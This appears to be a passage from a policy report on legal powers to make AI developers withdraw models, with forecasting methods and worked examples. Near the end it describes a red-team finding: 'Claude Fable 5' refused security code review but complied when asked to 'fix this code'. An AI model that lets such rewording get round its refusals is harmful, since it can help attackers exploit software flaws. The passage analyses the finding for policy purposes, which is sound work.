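The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh the injury. The agency can ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction or bring a slower case before its own administrative judge, and the company can appeal either result.

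The FTC has made companies delete AI models. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. In December 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from selling a tool that generated customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, it set that order aside to carry out the Trump administration's policy of removing obstacles to AI. The FTC's legal power had not changed, so a forecaster has to consider who runs the agency as well as what the statute allows.

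State attorneys general enforce similar consumer protection laws and can ask a state judge for an injunction. They often begin with a letter, such as the cease-and-desist letter California's attorney general sent xAI in January 2026 over Grok's sexualised images. Such a letter has no legal force, but it warns of a lawsuit. In court the state would have to prove a specific violation, and a judge would be more likely to order a company to change a feature or add a warning than to ban a whole model.

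The two best-known state laws on advanced AI contain no power to withdraw a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own published plan. A bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and let the attorney general seek injunctions.

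New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version that legislators passed in 2025 barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The New York law takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws could still help a regulator indirectly, because a developer violates them by breaking its safety plan or failing to report an incident, and either is easy to prove.

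### Data protection bans

Europe's privacy regulators can ban a company from processing personal data, and Italy used that power to take ChatGPT offline in one day. The ban can take effect before any hearing. A regulator that isn't the company's lead authority can still impose an urgent measure in its own country for up to three months. The company can appeal to a national court, as OpenAI eventually did successfully.

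The GDPR covers only personal data, so a regulator can't use it to withdraw a model for helping hackers. But if a model's training broke the law, regulators could order the developer to delete the unlawful training data or even the model itself, according to a December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's privacy regulators together. None of the disputes over ChatGPT, Grok or DeepSeek ended with such an order.

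### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China controls chatbots mainly before release. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a public service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. If the provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, officials can suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked. A company may seek administrative review or sue, but one that needs official approval for its next model has a strong reason not to.

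Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, the science ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. The fine for ignoring the order is at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines. The country's privacy regulator is more formidable, and it got DeepSeek to suspend downloads.

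The United Kingdom has no general AI law. The media regulator, Ofcom, can fine services covered by the Online Safety Act. In serious cases it can ask a court to order internet providers and app stores to cut off access to a service, or payment companies and advertisers to stop doing business with it. The court can make an interim order if waiting would be too risky. The Act protects users from certain content. Like European data protection law, it was not designed for a model that is dangerous because of what it can do for an attacker.

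### Pending proposals

The Remote Access Security Act is the narrowest U.S. proposal. It would give the Commerce Department clear authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, but the department would still have to decide which models to control. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington wants to switch leading models on and off, Congress should write proper standards and a defined procedure.

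Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked for something like that. In an essay published shortly before the June order, he wrote that the government should be able to block the deployment of a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with safeguards against political favouritism. He opposes a general pause, but in September he called for a slowdown, which Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, outlines legislation for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

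These measures would mostly apply before a model goes on sale, and none would let officials recall a model that customers already use. They could still reduce the need for recalls if testers found problems earlier. They would also give officials evidence from independent evaluators, which neither side had on 12 June.

Axios reported that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. The concern is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a start-up can't. Limiting the rules to the leading developers partly addresses this, but a growing company would still face them just as it became a serious rival. But Sacks also defended the June order, and a secret letter with no published standard leaves a company even more dependent on officials' goodwill.

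Soares reports that a European Commission spokesperson responded to Amodei's September proposal by saying the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce its safeguards. Benifei agrees that the legal powers exist but wants the AI Office to have more political backing, money and expertise to use them. He also wants clearer rules and fines large enough to discourage irresponsible companies.

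## Forecasting a developer's response, step by step

Past disputes over drugs, cars, household goods and AI models are enough to estimate how likely each of the five first responses is and how long a removal would take. The procedure has six steps: define the request, choose similar past cases, count what those companies did first, adjust for the facts of the new case, separately forecast how many days a removal would take, and decide which news would change the forecast. The multipliers and forecasts in this section are this report's own estimates. The arithmetic appears in full so that readers can substitute their own numbers.

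### Define the request

A forecast needs a question that anyone could later answer from public documents. For example, "If the Commission formally requests the withdrawal of this model under Article 93, will new customers in the EU still be able to get it 30 days later?" is better than "Will the developer cooperate with Brussels?", which is too vague.

The forecaster should also note:

- whether the regulator wants withdrawal, recall or restriction;
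- which versions and resellers the request covers;
- the deadline and the law it cites;
- the penalty for declining, and whether the demand takes effect at once.

Some of this can be hard to find out. Cornelißen reports that in September the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

Which past cases are relevant depends on the legal force of the regulator's demand. OpenAI in Italy in 2023 and Anthropic in June 2026 both received orders that took effect immediately, and both complied within about a day. Companies that received weaker demands have responded much less predictably.

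### Choose the nearest cases

Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class, and a forecast that starts from its record the "outside view". *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) argues that this approach is much more likely to produce a realistic estimate than reasoning from the details of a single case. But it can fail when the outcome has no precedent, such as the forced withdrawal across the EU of a leading model that businesses have used for months.

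The choice of cases can also bias the forecast. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) warns that hand-picked cases are prone to availability bias, the tendency to overrate whatever comes to mind easily. Anyone forecasting an AI dispute in late 2026 will think first of Claude Fable 5. *Multitudinous outside views* adds that there is no clear way to judge which events are similar.

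*Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021) describes a badly chosen reference class. An article gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election, partly because it had put him in a class of media-friendly candidates who "could never be president", a definition that assumed the conclusion. The remedy is to use the simplest class available or to average over several.

Past cases help people forecast conflicts. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, had experts list similar conflicts, rate how similar each one was, and match each one's outcome to a possible outcome of the new conflict. Across eight conflicts, 46% of these forecasts were right. Experts without a method were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Experts who could name at least two similar conflicts and had direct experience of the closest one did best, at 60%.

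A larger group of cases is probably safer still. In *The outside view*, Collins cites a study of private equity decisions in which an outside view beat a few familiar analogies. Since even the best-informed experts were wrong four times in ten, a forecaster should hesitate to assign any single response to a request a probability much above 60%.

### Count first responses

For a yes/no question, the standard way to turn a small count into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If *k* of *n* companies did something, the chance that the next one will do it is:

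probability = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Sevilla and Erdil (2022) explain in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that the rule amounts to adding one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the real cases. It follows from treating every underlying rate as equally likely at the start, updating on the cases, and taking the average. It prevents a forecaster from concluding that something is certain because it happened twice. Both developers that received an immediate order obeyed it, so the rule gives a (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 75%, chance of compliance.

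With five possible responses, the formula becomes:

probability = (k + 1) / (n + 5)

van Enk (2014), in *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics*, gives the general version, in which the number added to *n* is the number of possible outcomes. He also gives the standard deviation, a measure of how far off the estimate could easily be. For five outcomes it is the square root of p(1 − p) / (n + 6), where *p* is the estimated probability. For a yes/no question, *n* + 3 replaces *n* + 6, so the 75% for immediate orders has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

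The two formulas can give different results for the same data. If two of seven companies complied, the yes/no formula puts the chance of compliance at 33% and the five-way formula puts it at 25%, because the second allows for four ways of not complying. The forecaster should choose the question first and then use one formula throughout.

The next table shows the number of cases and the starting probability for each first response. It leaves out Vioxx (no request), Lakkzoom (no recorded answer), the two immediate orders, and the two AI matters in which nobody asked for a product change.

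| First response | Drugs (13 cases, 13 companies) | Cars and household goods (10 cases, 9 companies) | AI (7 cases, 4 companies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 7 (44%) | 2 (14%) | 2 (20%) |
| Partial measure | 0 (6%) | 1 (14%) | 2 (28%) |
| Delay | 1 (11%) | 1 (14%) | 0 (11%) |
| Contest | 3 (22%) | 2 (21%) | 0 (11%) |
| Refuse | 2 (17%) | 4 (36%) | 3 (30%) |

The percentages count each company once, because a company's responses to different regulators are not independent. DeepSeek accounts for three of the seven AI cases, so each counts as a third, and X's two cases count as half each. Compliance in the AI column adds up to five-sixths of a company, and (5/6 + 1) / (4 + 5) is about 20%.

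These numbers are weak evidence. The AI column contains four real companies and five imaginary ones, and its 11% figures for delay and for contest come entirely from the imaginary ones. The 20% for compliance has a standard deviation of 13 points.

### Allow for the disputes nobody recorded

The counts leave out most quiet agreements. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, review four decades of research on this problem and conclude that the disputes that reach trial are not a random sample. When both sides can see who would win, they usually settle, so the cases that reach a judge tend to be close. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990) similarly warns against generalising from appeal cases, which are a tiny and unrepresentative share of all disputes.

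American consumer products show roughly how large the bias is. In eight of the ten car and household cases in the table, the company did not comply at first. But the count by Mays implies that companies failed to cooperate in only 22% of all recalls and warnings in 2025. Its total of 541 is one short of the 542 that CPSC (2026) announced for the year. The 2024 figures from Public Interest Network, 305 recalls and 63 warnings, give 17%.

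These rates are too low for forecasting a first response, because they include recalls that no regulator asked for and count companies that refused at first, such as Peloton, as cooperative. The share of companies that resist at first is probably between 22% and 80%, and closer to 22%.

Counts also miss refusals that draw little attention. GAO's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors, examined 25 investigations, covering about 37 million vehicles, in which NHTSA had asked for a recall and later closed the case without ordering one. NHTSA dropped 21 because it decided the risk was too small to pursue, one because it lost in court, and three because they resembled the case it had lost. In nine of the 25, the manufacturer had taken a smaller step that satisfied investigators, such as a partial recall. The dispute became prominent because a consumer group published a list,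 so partial measures are probably more common than the counts suggest.

The correction depends on when the forecast starts. If an official has just raised the idea of withdrawal in private, the forecaster should increase the probabilities of compliance and of a partial measure. If the regulator has made a formal request after months of talks, the recorded disputes are a better comparison, because companies willing to agree quietly have already done so.

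Cases can also depend on each other because one regulator started them together. Sedgwick (2025) reports that the CPSC issued a record 28 recalls and warnings in one week of May 2025. Lawyers noted that the agency issued all of those announced on 15 May without the companies' approval, and that most were for products from China. Counting them as independent refusals would measure the agency's priorities more than the companies' behavior.

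Drug companies may be a poor guide to AI developers. None of the 13 offered a partial measure first, which is much easier with a hosted model than with a pill. The 44% for compliance is probably too high for AI, and the 6% for partial measures is certainly too low. The drug cases are still useful for the EU's procedure, because in both the product can stay on sale during a slow process. A forecaster who uses them should check how the result changes without them.

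### Adjust for the facts of the case

The forecaster now multiplies each starting probability by a factor that reflects the new case, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Collins advises adjusting cautiously, so each factor is between ⅓ and 3.

| Input | Multiplier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Comply × 1½ if deaths or injuries clearly trace to the product | Allergan agreed on the first day; Amgen did not |
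| Share of revenue | Comply × ½ if the product is a main source of income | Google gave way over Gemma, a minor product |
| Availability of a fix | Partial measure × 3 for a hosted model, × 2 for an open-weight one | Tesla and X changed their software |
| Substitutes | Comply × 1½ if customers can move to the developer's older model; × ⅔ if rivals' models have the same flaw | Pfizer still had Celebrex; Anthropic pointed to GPT-5.5 |
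| Legal risk | Comply × ½ if the regulator has no penalty it can collect; contest × 1½ if there is a costly decision to challenge, × ½ if the company can cheaply ignore it | Genentech and Covis used their hearings; DeepSeek ignored Berlin |
| Reach | Refuse × ½ if the regulator can act against local staff, sales or assets | DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea, where it chose to stay |

The model that Klerman and Lee review helps explain why large stakes make a contest more likely. In it, two sides go to court if the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that chance by more than their combined savings from settling divided by the amount at stake. Suppose a lawsuit costs the two sides €10 million more than a settlement. With €20 million at stake, their estimates must differ by more than 50 percentage points. With €1 billion at stake, a difference of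 just over one point is enough. The model assumes a money claim in which one side gains what the other loses. A withdrawal doesn't fit that assumption, so the model supports only the direction of the adjustment, not its size.

Role play is a useful check on the forecast. In the thesis *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, 62% of forecasts from simulated interactions were correct, against 45% from structured analogies and about a third from game theorists. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that role play reduced error by 47%. For an AI dispute, a few people could play the developer's chief executive, its lawyers, a large customer and the regulator, using a realistic letter and deadline. If they reach an outcome the forecast gave a 5% chance, the forecaster has probably overlooked something.

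### Forecast the days separately

A company's first response affects how long removal takes but does not determine it. Sarepta and ARC both refused at first, but only Sarepta gave in soon afterward.

| First response | Days to removal, agreement or fix in past cases |
|---|---|
| Comply | Usually 0 to 15; 60 for Tesla's Autopilot update |
| Partial measure | 2 (Gemma) and 7 (Grok) to the first change; no model withdrawn |
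| Delay | 28 (Opana ER) and about 150 (Shenzhen Haitan) |
| Contest | 27, about 90, 337, 913 and about nine years |
| Refuse | 4, 15, 18 and 173; Amgen and ARC unfinished after more than 188 days and three years |

The row for refusals covers only the older industries. DeepSeek's app left Italy's app stores in one day, but no removal was announced after Berlin's request. Of the six companies in the older industries that refused, three gave in within 18 days and the other three were still resisting after 170. A company that doesn't reverse quickly may therefore hold out for a long time, and an average would describe neither group well.

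Once a dispute is under way, the time it has already lasted helps predict how much longer it will last. Sevilla and Erdil adapt Laplace's rule to time. If nothing has happened in *T* days, the chance that nothing will happen in the next *t* days is 1 / (1 + t/T). Tavneos was still on sale 188 days after the FDA's request, so the formula gives a 50% chance of it remaining on sale for another 188 days and a 34% chance for another year. A known hearing date or deadline is better evidence than the formula.

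The formula does badly when a forecaster already has reason to expect a long wait. The Commission made no known Article 93 request in the first 125 days of its new powers. From that record, the formula gives a 74% chance of a first request within a year. That is much too high, given that the Commission took two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act and its AI evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

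### Decide in advance what news would matter

A forecaster who lists the important developments beforehand is less likely to overreact to headlines.

| News | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| An order that takes effect at once | Use the order cases: 75% comply |
| Tests show that the developer's fix fails | Remove the × 3 for a partial measure |
| The developer launches a successor to the model | Remove the × ½ for share of revenue |
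| Investigators trace deaths to the model | Comply × 1½ |
| A cloud provider or major customer drops the model | Shorten the time to removal |
| The developer announces that it will leave the market | Move most of the probability to refusal, and expect removal within days |

Judging by the past cases, a spokesman's warning, a company's public protest or an open letter should change little.

### Example 1: the Commission invokes Article 93 against a US developer

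Suppose the European Commission, after months of talks, formally asks a large American developer to withdraw a leading hosted model from the EU because it helps people hack into computer systems. The developer has an EU office. The model has been on sale for six months, and nobody has traced a death to it.

The starting probabilities are the average of the AI and drug columns. The model matters to the developer's income, which halves the probability of compliance. The developer can change its filters, which triples the probability of a partial measure. The request is a costly decision that the developer could challenge in court, which multiplies the probability of a contest by 1½. The Commission can fine a company with European sales, which halves the probability of refusal. The two adjustments for substitutes cancel out, because customers can return to an older model but rivals' models probably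 have the same flaw.

The last two columns estimate how likely the model is to be off the EU market, given each response. They ignore ordinary retirement.

| First response | Start | Multiplier | Forecast | Gone within 30 days | Gone within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 32% | ½ | 14% | 95% | 100% |
| Partial measure | 17% | 3 | 44% | 5% | 15% |
| Delay | 11% | 1 | 10% | 20% | 60% |
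| Contest | 17% | 1½ | 22% | 5% | 30% |
| Refuse | 23% | ½ | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Total | 100% | | 100% | 22% | 38% |

The developer will most likely respond first by offering better filters, perhaps with commitments that the Commission can make binding. The first changes would probably take 7 to 60 days. There is a 62% chance that the model will still be on sale in the EU after a year. If it leaves the EU market before then, it will likely do so after 1 to 300 days.

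The forecast depends most on whether a fix is available. If the Commission's tests had already shown that filters don't work, the multiplier of 3 would no longer apply. The probability of a partial measure would then fall to 21%, and contesting the request would become the most likely response, at 31%.

The choice of past cases affects the forecast almost as much. Excluding the drug cases raises the probability of a partial measure to 61% and lowers the probability of compliance to 7%. If the model earned the developer little, the probability of compliance would rise to 25%. An interim measure would raise it to about 75%, although lawyers could dispute whether the Commission may order one.

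### Example 2: a US agency with no power to compel asks for a chatbot to be pulled

In this example, a federal agency publicly asks a well-known American developer to take its main chatbot offline because it gives dangerous medical advice. The agency can only make recommendations. Nobody has confirmed a death or tested whether rival chatbots give similar advice.

The starting probabilities average the AI column with the columns for cars and household goods, where regulators also rely heavily on publicity. The probability of compliance is multiplied by ½ twice, once because the chatbot is the developer's main product and once because there is no penalty. The probability of contesting the request is multiplied by ½ because there is no order to challenge, and that of a partial measure is again multiplied by 3.

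| First response | Start | Multiplier | Forecast | Gone within 30 days | Gone within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 17% | ¼ | 4% | 95% | 100% |
| Partial measure | 21% | 3 | 52% | 1% | 5% |
| Delay | 13% | 1 | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Contest | 16% | ½ | 7% | 0% | 5% |
| Refuse | 33% | 1 | 27% | 3% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | | 100% | 6% | 11% |

The developer would most likely respond in 2 to 14 days by adding a warning, blocking some medical questions or sending them to another model. Google and X acted about as fast over Gemma and Grok. If the chatbot goes offline within a year, that would likely happen after 1 to 200 days. Any outage would probably last weeks, as most earlier ones did.

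A fix again has the largest effect. If the developer had no credible one, refusal would become the most likely response, at 41%.

The forecast would also change if a more powerful part of the government, such as the Commerce Department, backed the request. The developer would then have to consider that it might get an order like the one Anthropic received. Removing the penalty adjustment and halving the probability of refusal gives 8% for compliance, 15% for refusal and 58% for a partial measure. Compliance is still unlikely because the agency is asking the company to withdraw its main product.

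### Example 3: a European regulator asks a foreign developer to withdraw an open-weight model

Finally, suppose a European regulator asks a Chinese developer with no EU office to delete the official download of an open-weight model. Thousands of people already have copies.

Three Chinese companies that dealt with regulators abroad (DeepSeek, the inflator maker DTN and Shenzhen Haitan) are a better comparison than the AI and car columns, which include too many companies with a strong local presence. DeepSeek's three cases again count as one company, so they contribute one-third to compliance and two-thirds to refusal. DTN contested and Haitan delayed. With *n* = 3, the starting probability of refusal is (2/3 + 1) / (3 + 5), or 21%.

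Compliance is multiplied by ½ because the regulator would struggle to collect a fine, and contesting the request is multiplied by ½ because ignoring it is cheaper than suing. A partial measure, such as a new licence or a safer version for future downloads, is multiplied by 2. Delay is multiplied by 1½ because sellers that never answer a regulator rarely become well-documented cases, so the recorded cases understate it. Reach gets no adjustment because the choice of companies already reflects it, and adjusting again would count it twice.

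| First response | Start | Multiplier | Forecast | Official download gone within 30 days | Gone within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 17% | ½ | 8% | 90% | 100% |
| Partial measure | 12% | 2 | 24% | 5% | 15% |
| Delay | 25% | 1½ | 36% | 5% | 20% |
| Contest | 25% | ½ | 12% | 0% | 20% |
| Refuse | 21% | 1 | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | | 100% | 10% | 22% |

This is the least reliable of the three forecasts. It is based on three companies, none of which had to withdraw published weights, and no past case supports the 24% probability of a partial measure. If the official download disappears within a year, that will probably take 2 to 300 days. Other copies would remain available indefinitely, so this range measures only the developer's behaviour.

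The developer's interest in Europe has the largest effect. If it sold cloud services there or wanted to open an office, its position would resemble DeepSeek's in South Korea. Removing the adjustments for an uncollectable fine and for silence, and halving the chance of refusal, raises compliance to 19% and lowers refusal to 12%. A regulator could also ask the sites that host the model to remove it, which might make the official copy disappear within days whatever the developer decides.

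## Which legal powers make a withdrawal request effective

In all three worked forecasts, the model or its official download would most likely still be available a year after the request. Regulators with the right powers can make withdrawal more likely. An order that takes effect immediately does the most to get a hosted model offline. Testing staff, published conditions and quick review help ensure that the order is justified and that the model is safer when it returns. No power in force in late 2026 clearly combines all of these.

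### What counts as effective

A withdrawal request is effective if it makes the model unavailable soon enough to prevent the harm, keeps it unavailable for as long as the reason for withdrawal lasts, and requires removing no more than necessary.

Most past disputes fail at least one of these tests. Makena's withdrawal came too late to protect the women who took it while Covis kept it on sale. Malaysia let Grok return after 12 days, although reporters could still get it to produce sexualised images. The US order of June 2026 took Fable 5 offline within hours, but it also cut off access to Mythos 5 for organisations that the government had approved.

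Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT comes closest to passing all four tests, but it still cut off every user in Italy over problems that OpenAI mostly fixed with notices and forms.

A company's agreement is a poor measure of whether a withdrawal request worked. Tesla agreed to recall its Autopilot software, but four months after the update, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked.

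### Seven features and the cases behind them

An order that takes effect before the hearing shortens a dispute more than any other legal power. OpenAI and Anthropic each obeyed such an order within about a day, whereas Genentech and Covis kept their drug approvals while their hearings lasted. But companies also differ in how willing they are to resist. Triangle Pharmanaturals held out in its kratom dispute until it was ordered to recall its products, while Eisai withdrew Belviq without any order. The power to issue an immediate order matters most against a company that wants to resist and has something to lose.

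To be effective, a penalty has to outweigh what the company earns by waiting. Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal charges in a letter, and the company complied that evening, whereas Takata held out for about three months against NHTSA's small daily fines. The exception is Google, which gave way over Gemma to a senator who could not fine it, but it lost very little by doing so.

Regulators who can speak publicly can turn customers against a product. Peloton gave in soon after the CPSC's warning, though publicity has not persuaded ARC, which is little known, to do the same. Public warnings pose a problem for AI regulators that the CPSC did not face, because describing a jailbreak in detail teaches attackers how to use it, while a vague warning is easy for the developer to dismiss.

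Technical staff matter when a developer offers a fix, because the regulator has to judge whether it is adequate. CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes to Fable 5, and Anthropic then made further changes. Italy's regulator needed much less expertise in 2023, because anyone could see whether ChatGPT had a privacy notice and an age check.

Legal power over resellers and hosts matters most when several companies supply the same product. The FDA's order against Makena also took the generic versions off the market, whereas Berlin's notice to Apple and Google about DeepSeek's app led to no announced removal. Regulators seldom need this power for a hosted model, because the developer can usually cut off its resellers itself.

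When a regulator publishes its conditions for return, the developer knows what to do and outsiders can check whether it did it. ChatGPT returned 16 days after the Italian regulator had set out its conditions. Anthropic's models came back in under three weeks on secret terms, so a fast return doesn't require published conditions. But the secrecy meant that OpenAI, which was holding back GPT-5.6 at the time, could not see what the government was asking of Anthropic, according to a source quoted by Axios.

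Prompt review limits the damage from a mistaken order but can delay a sound one, as it did when the EU's General Court briefly suspended the revocation of the drug Ocaliva's authorisation. American food law handles this conflict better because the company has to stop selling before its hearing.

### How today's powers score

In this table, 2 means the regulator clearly has the feature, 1 means it has the feature in part or lawyers dispute whether it does, and 0 means it lacks the feature. The scores are judgments based on the wording of the laws and the few cases so far.

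| Power | Effect before a hearing | Penalty against revenue | Public statements | Testing staff | Reach over hosts | Published return terms | Prompt review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU request under Article 93 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| EU interim measure | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| EU order against a developer's own AI product | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| US "is informed" letter | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
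| US consumer protection injunction | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GDPR ban on processing data | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Adding up the scores in each row would be misleading, because high scores elsewhere do not make a slow power faster. The American letter works best for getting a model offline, but it is the worst option for correcting a mistake. The GDPR ban has the best balance, but it does not work against a model that helps hackers.

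The EU's interim measure scores 1 for early effect because the Commission may not have the power to order one against a model. If EU judges upheld that power, the Commission could stop a model at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend the order within days. That would be a better combination of speed and court review than the Commerce Department has.

### Who can test a model

Stan reported that the Commission unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff in late July. In September the New York Times put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Forkast counts about 165 employees in the whole AI Office after recent hiring. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Eight think tanks later asked for the same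 number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). A withdrawal case that occupied ten specialists would take up about a quarter of today's unit.

The European Commission has some outside help. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and confidential channels through which developers' staff and business customers can report violations. Those channels could matter a great deal because a small unit will probably learn of most problems from other people.

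More staff would not fix everything. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier* that developers still partly define the standards officials apply. Developers decide what "safe" means, which test counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose that these are choices. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would show what developers had decided without dictating what they should decide. Hungary's proposal to place EU safety teams inside the companies would give officials better access, but they would still need their own standard to judge what they saw.

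In the United States, the offices that test models are separate from those that can restrict them. Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the House hearing in July that CAISI assesses the risks of models, according to S&P Global. He also said that, unlike licences, letters like Anthropic's don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. In June a House committee approved a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

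The Fable 5 dispute shows why the choice of test matters as much as the number of testers. According to Katie Moussouris, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Amazon's researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, she says, but agreed when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

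The "fix this code" technique shows that someone could get round a refusal, but not that an attacker would gain anything. Zvi proposes a better experiment. Testers would take real, unrepaired software in which Mythos had found a usable flaw that weaker models could not exploit. Without knowing where the flaw was, they would try the technique on Fable 5 and then make the same attempt with the weaker models. If Fable 5 did no better, the bypass would have added nothing. Regulators with their own staff could run this comparison before asking for a withdrawal, and again on the developer's fix.

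### The case against strong powers

Critics think the June order shows how officials will use any strong power. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, points out that all software has flaws that need patching. If one reported flaw can justify a shutdown, officials could withdraw any model at any time, and a rival or business partner could trigger the process with a phone call. The critics have a point about the evidence, since weaker models could reproduce Amazon's finding.

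They also fear political orders. R Street says the order targeted a company already in a legal fight with the administration, and that any future administration can now use the same tool on any developer it dislikes. One person familiar with the matter told Axios the lasting effect would be that "companies will not screw with the White House." Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that, by R Street's account, explicitly barred mandatory licensing or advance clearance of leading models. The letter in effect imposed both on one company. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at Kessler's hearing that officials increasingly make policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

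A withdrawal also takes the model away from people who use it for defence. Attackers can move to another model, including one they run themselves, while a hospital or a bank has to get approval for a replacement. CyberScoop expected even the agreed fix, a new filter, to make defensive work with Fable 5 harder.

Customers and allies may stop trusting a supplier whose models a government can shut off overnight. Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked Washington to exempt British people and companies from the June order, but Washington refused. Zvi notes that the order also threatened the access of the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Alex Stamos, who organised the security experts' open letter, said companies were signing backup contracts with non-American suppliers and setting up open-weight models. The critics' most serious point about safety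 is that regulators who withdraw hosted models too readily will push customers towards open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

### Replies, and proposals for a better power

Some people who thought the June order was baseless still want the government to have the power to order a model withdrawn. Zvi, for example, sees no real jailbreak in Amazon's finding, but he argues that the White House must be able to have a model taken offline for a good reason, and that Anthropic should have complied while disputing the order. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, he expects that a company will one day insist its model is fine and be badly wrong.

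Another reply is that leaving the law unchanged would not protect anyone from arbitrary orders, because the Commerce Department already issues them. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that even a justified order was a problem because officials had to improvise with laws not written for AI and the company got no due process. Bullock wants Congress to replace those improvised powers with a statute. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on releasing models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". His bureau's discretion lets it act fast, but the FDA's food recall law is also fast, and it sets a standard of proof and a deadline for the hearing.

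Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the most developed proposal, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, describes its emergency power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, sale or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill pairs this with several safeguards:

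- a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and Commerce can renew it only with a fresh finding;
- the company gets an expedited hearing, at which the government has to prove its case;
- Commerce must lift the order once the risk has passed;
- no other federal official, including the president, may restrict a leading model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

This power would score 2 in the table for both early effect and prompt review, which no current power does. The last safeguard most directly addresses the fear of politically motivated orders, although an administration could still claim to be acting on other grounds.

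The penalty is up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Fines could therefore reach $3.65 billion in a year, so a developer that earned more than that from one model could in theory pay them and keep the model deployed. Criminal liability for wilful violations makes this unlikely.

The bill does little to ensure that the power is used at the right time. It defines catastrophic risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, and Amazon's finding would probably not have met that standard. Critics of the June order would welcome that result, while officials who feared what else Fable 5 might do would consider it a gap. Only the auditors of roughly five of the largest developers would have to alert Commerce to an imminent risk. The bill gives the government no power to demand documents and provides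 no money for the new office. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still hoping for a committee vote in September.

Developers have also made proposals. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's June framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse a release, whereas the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not even block one. Once customers have the model, only the power to reverse a release helps.

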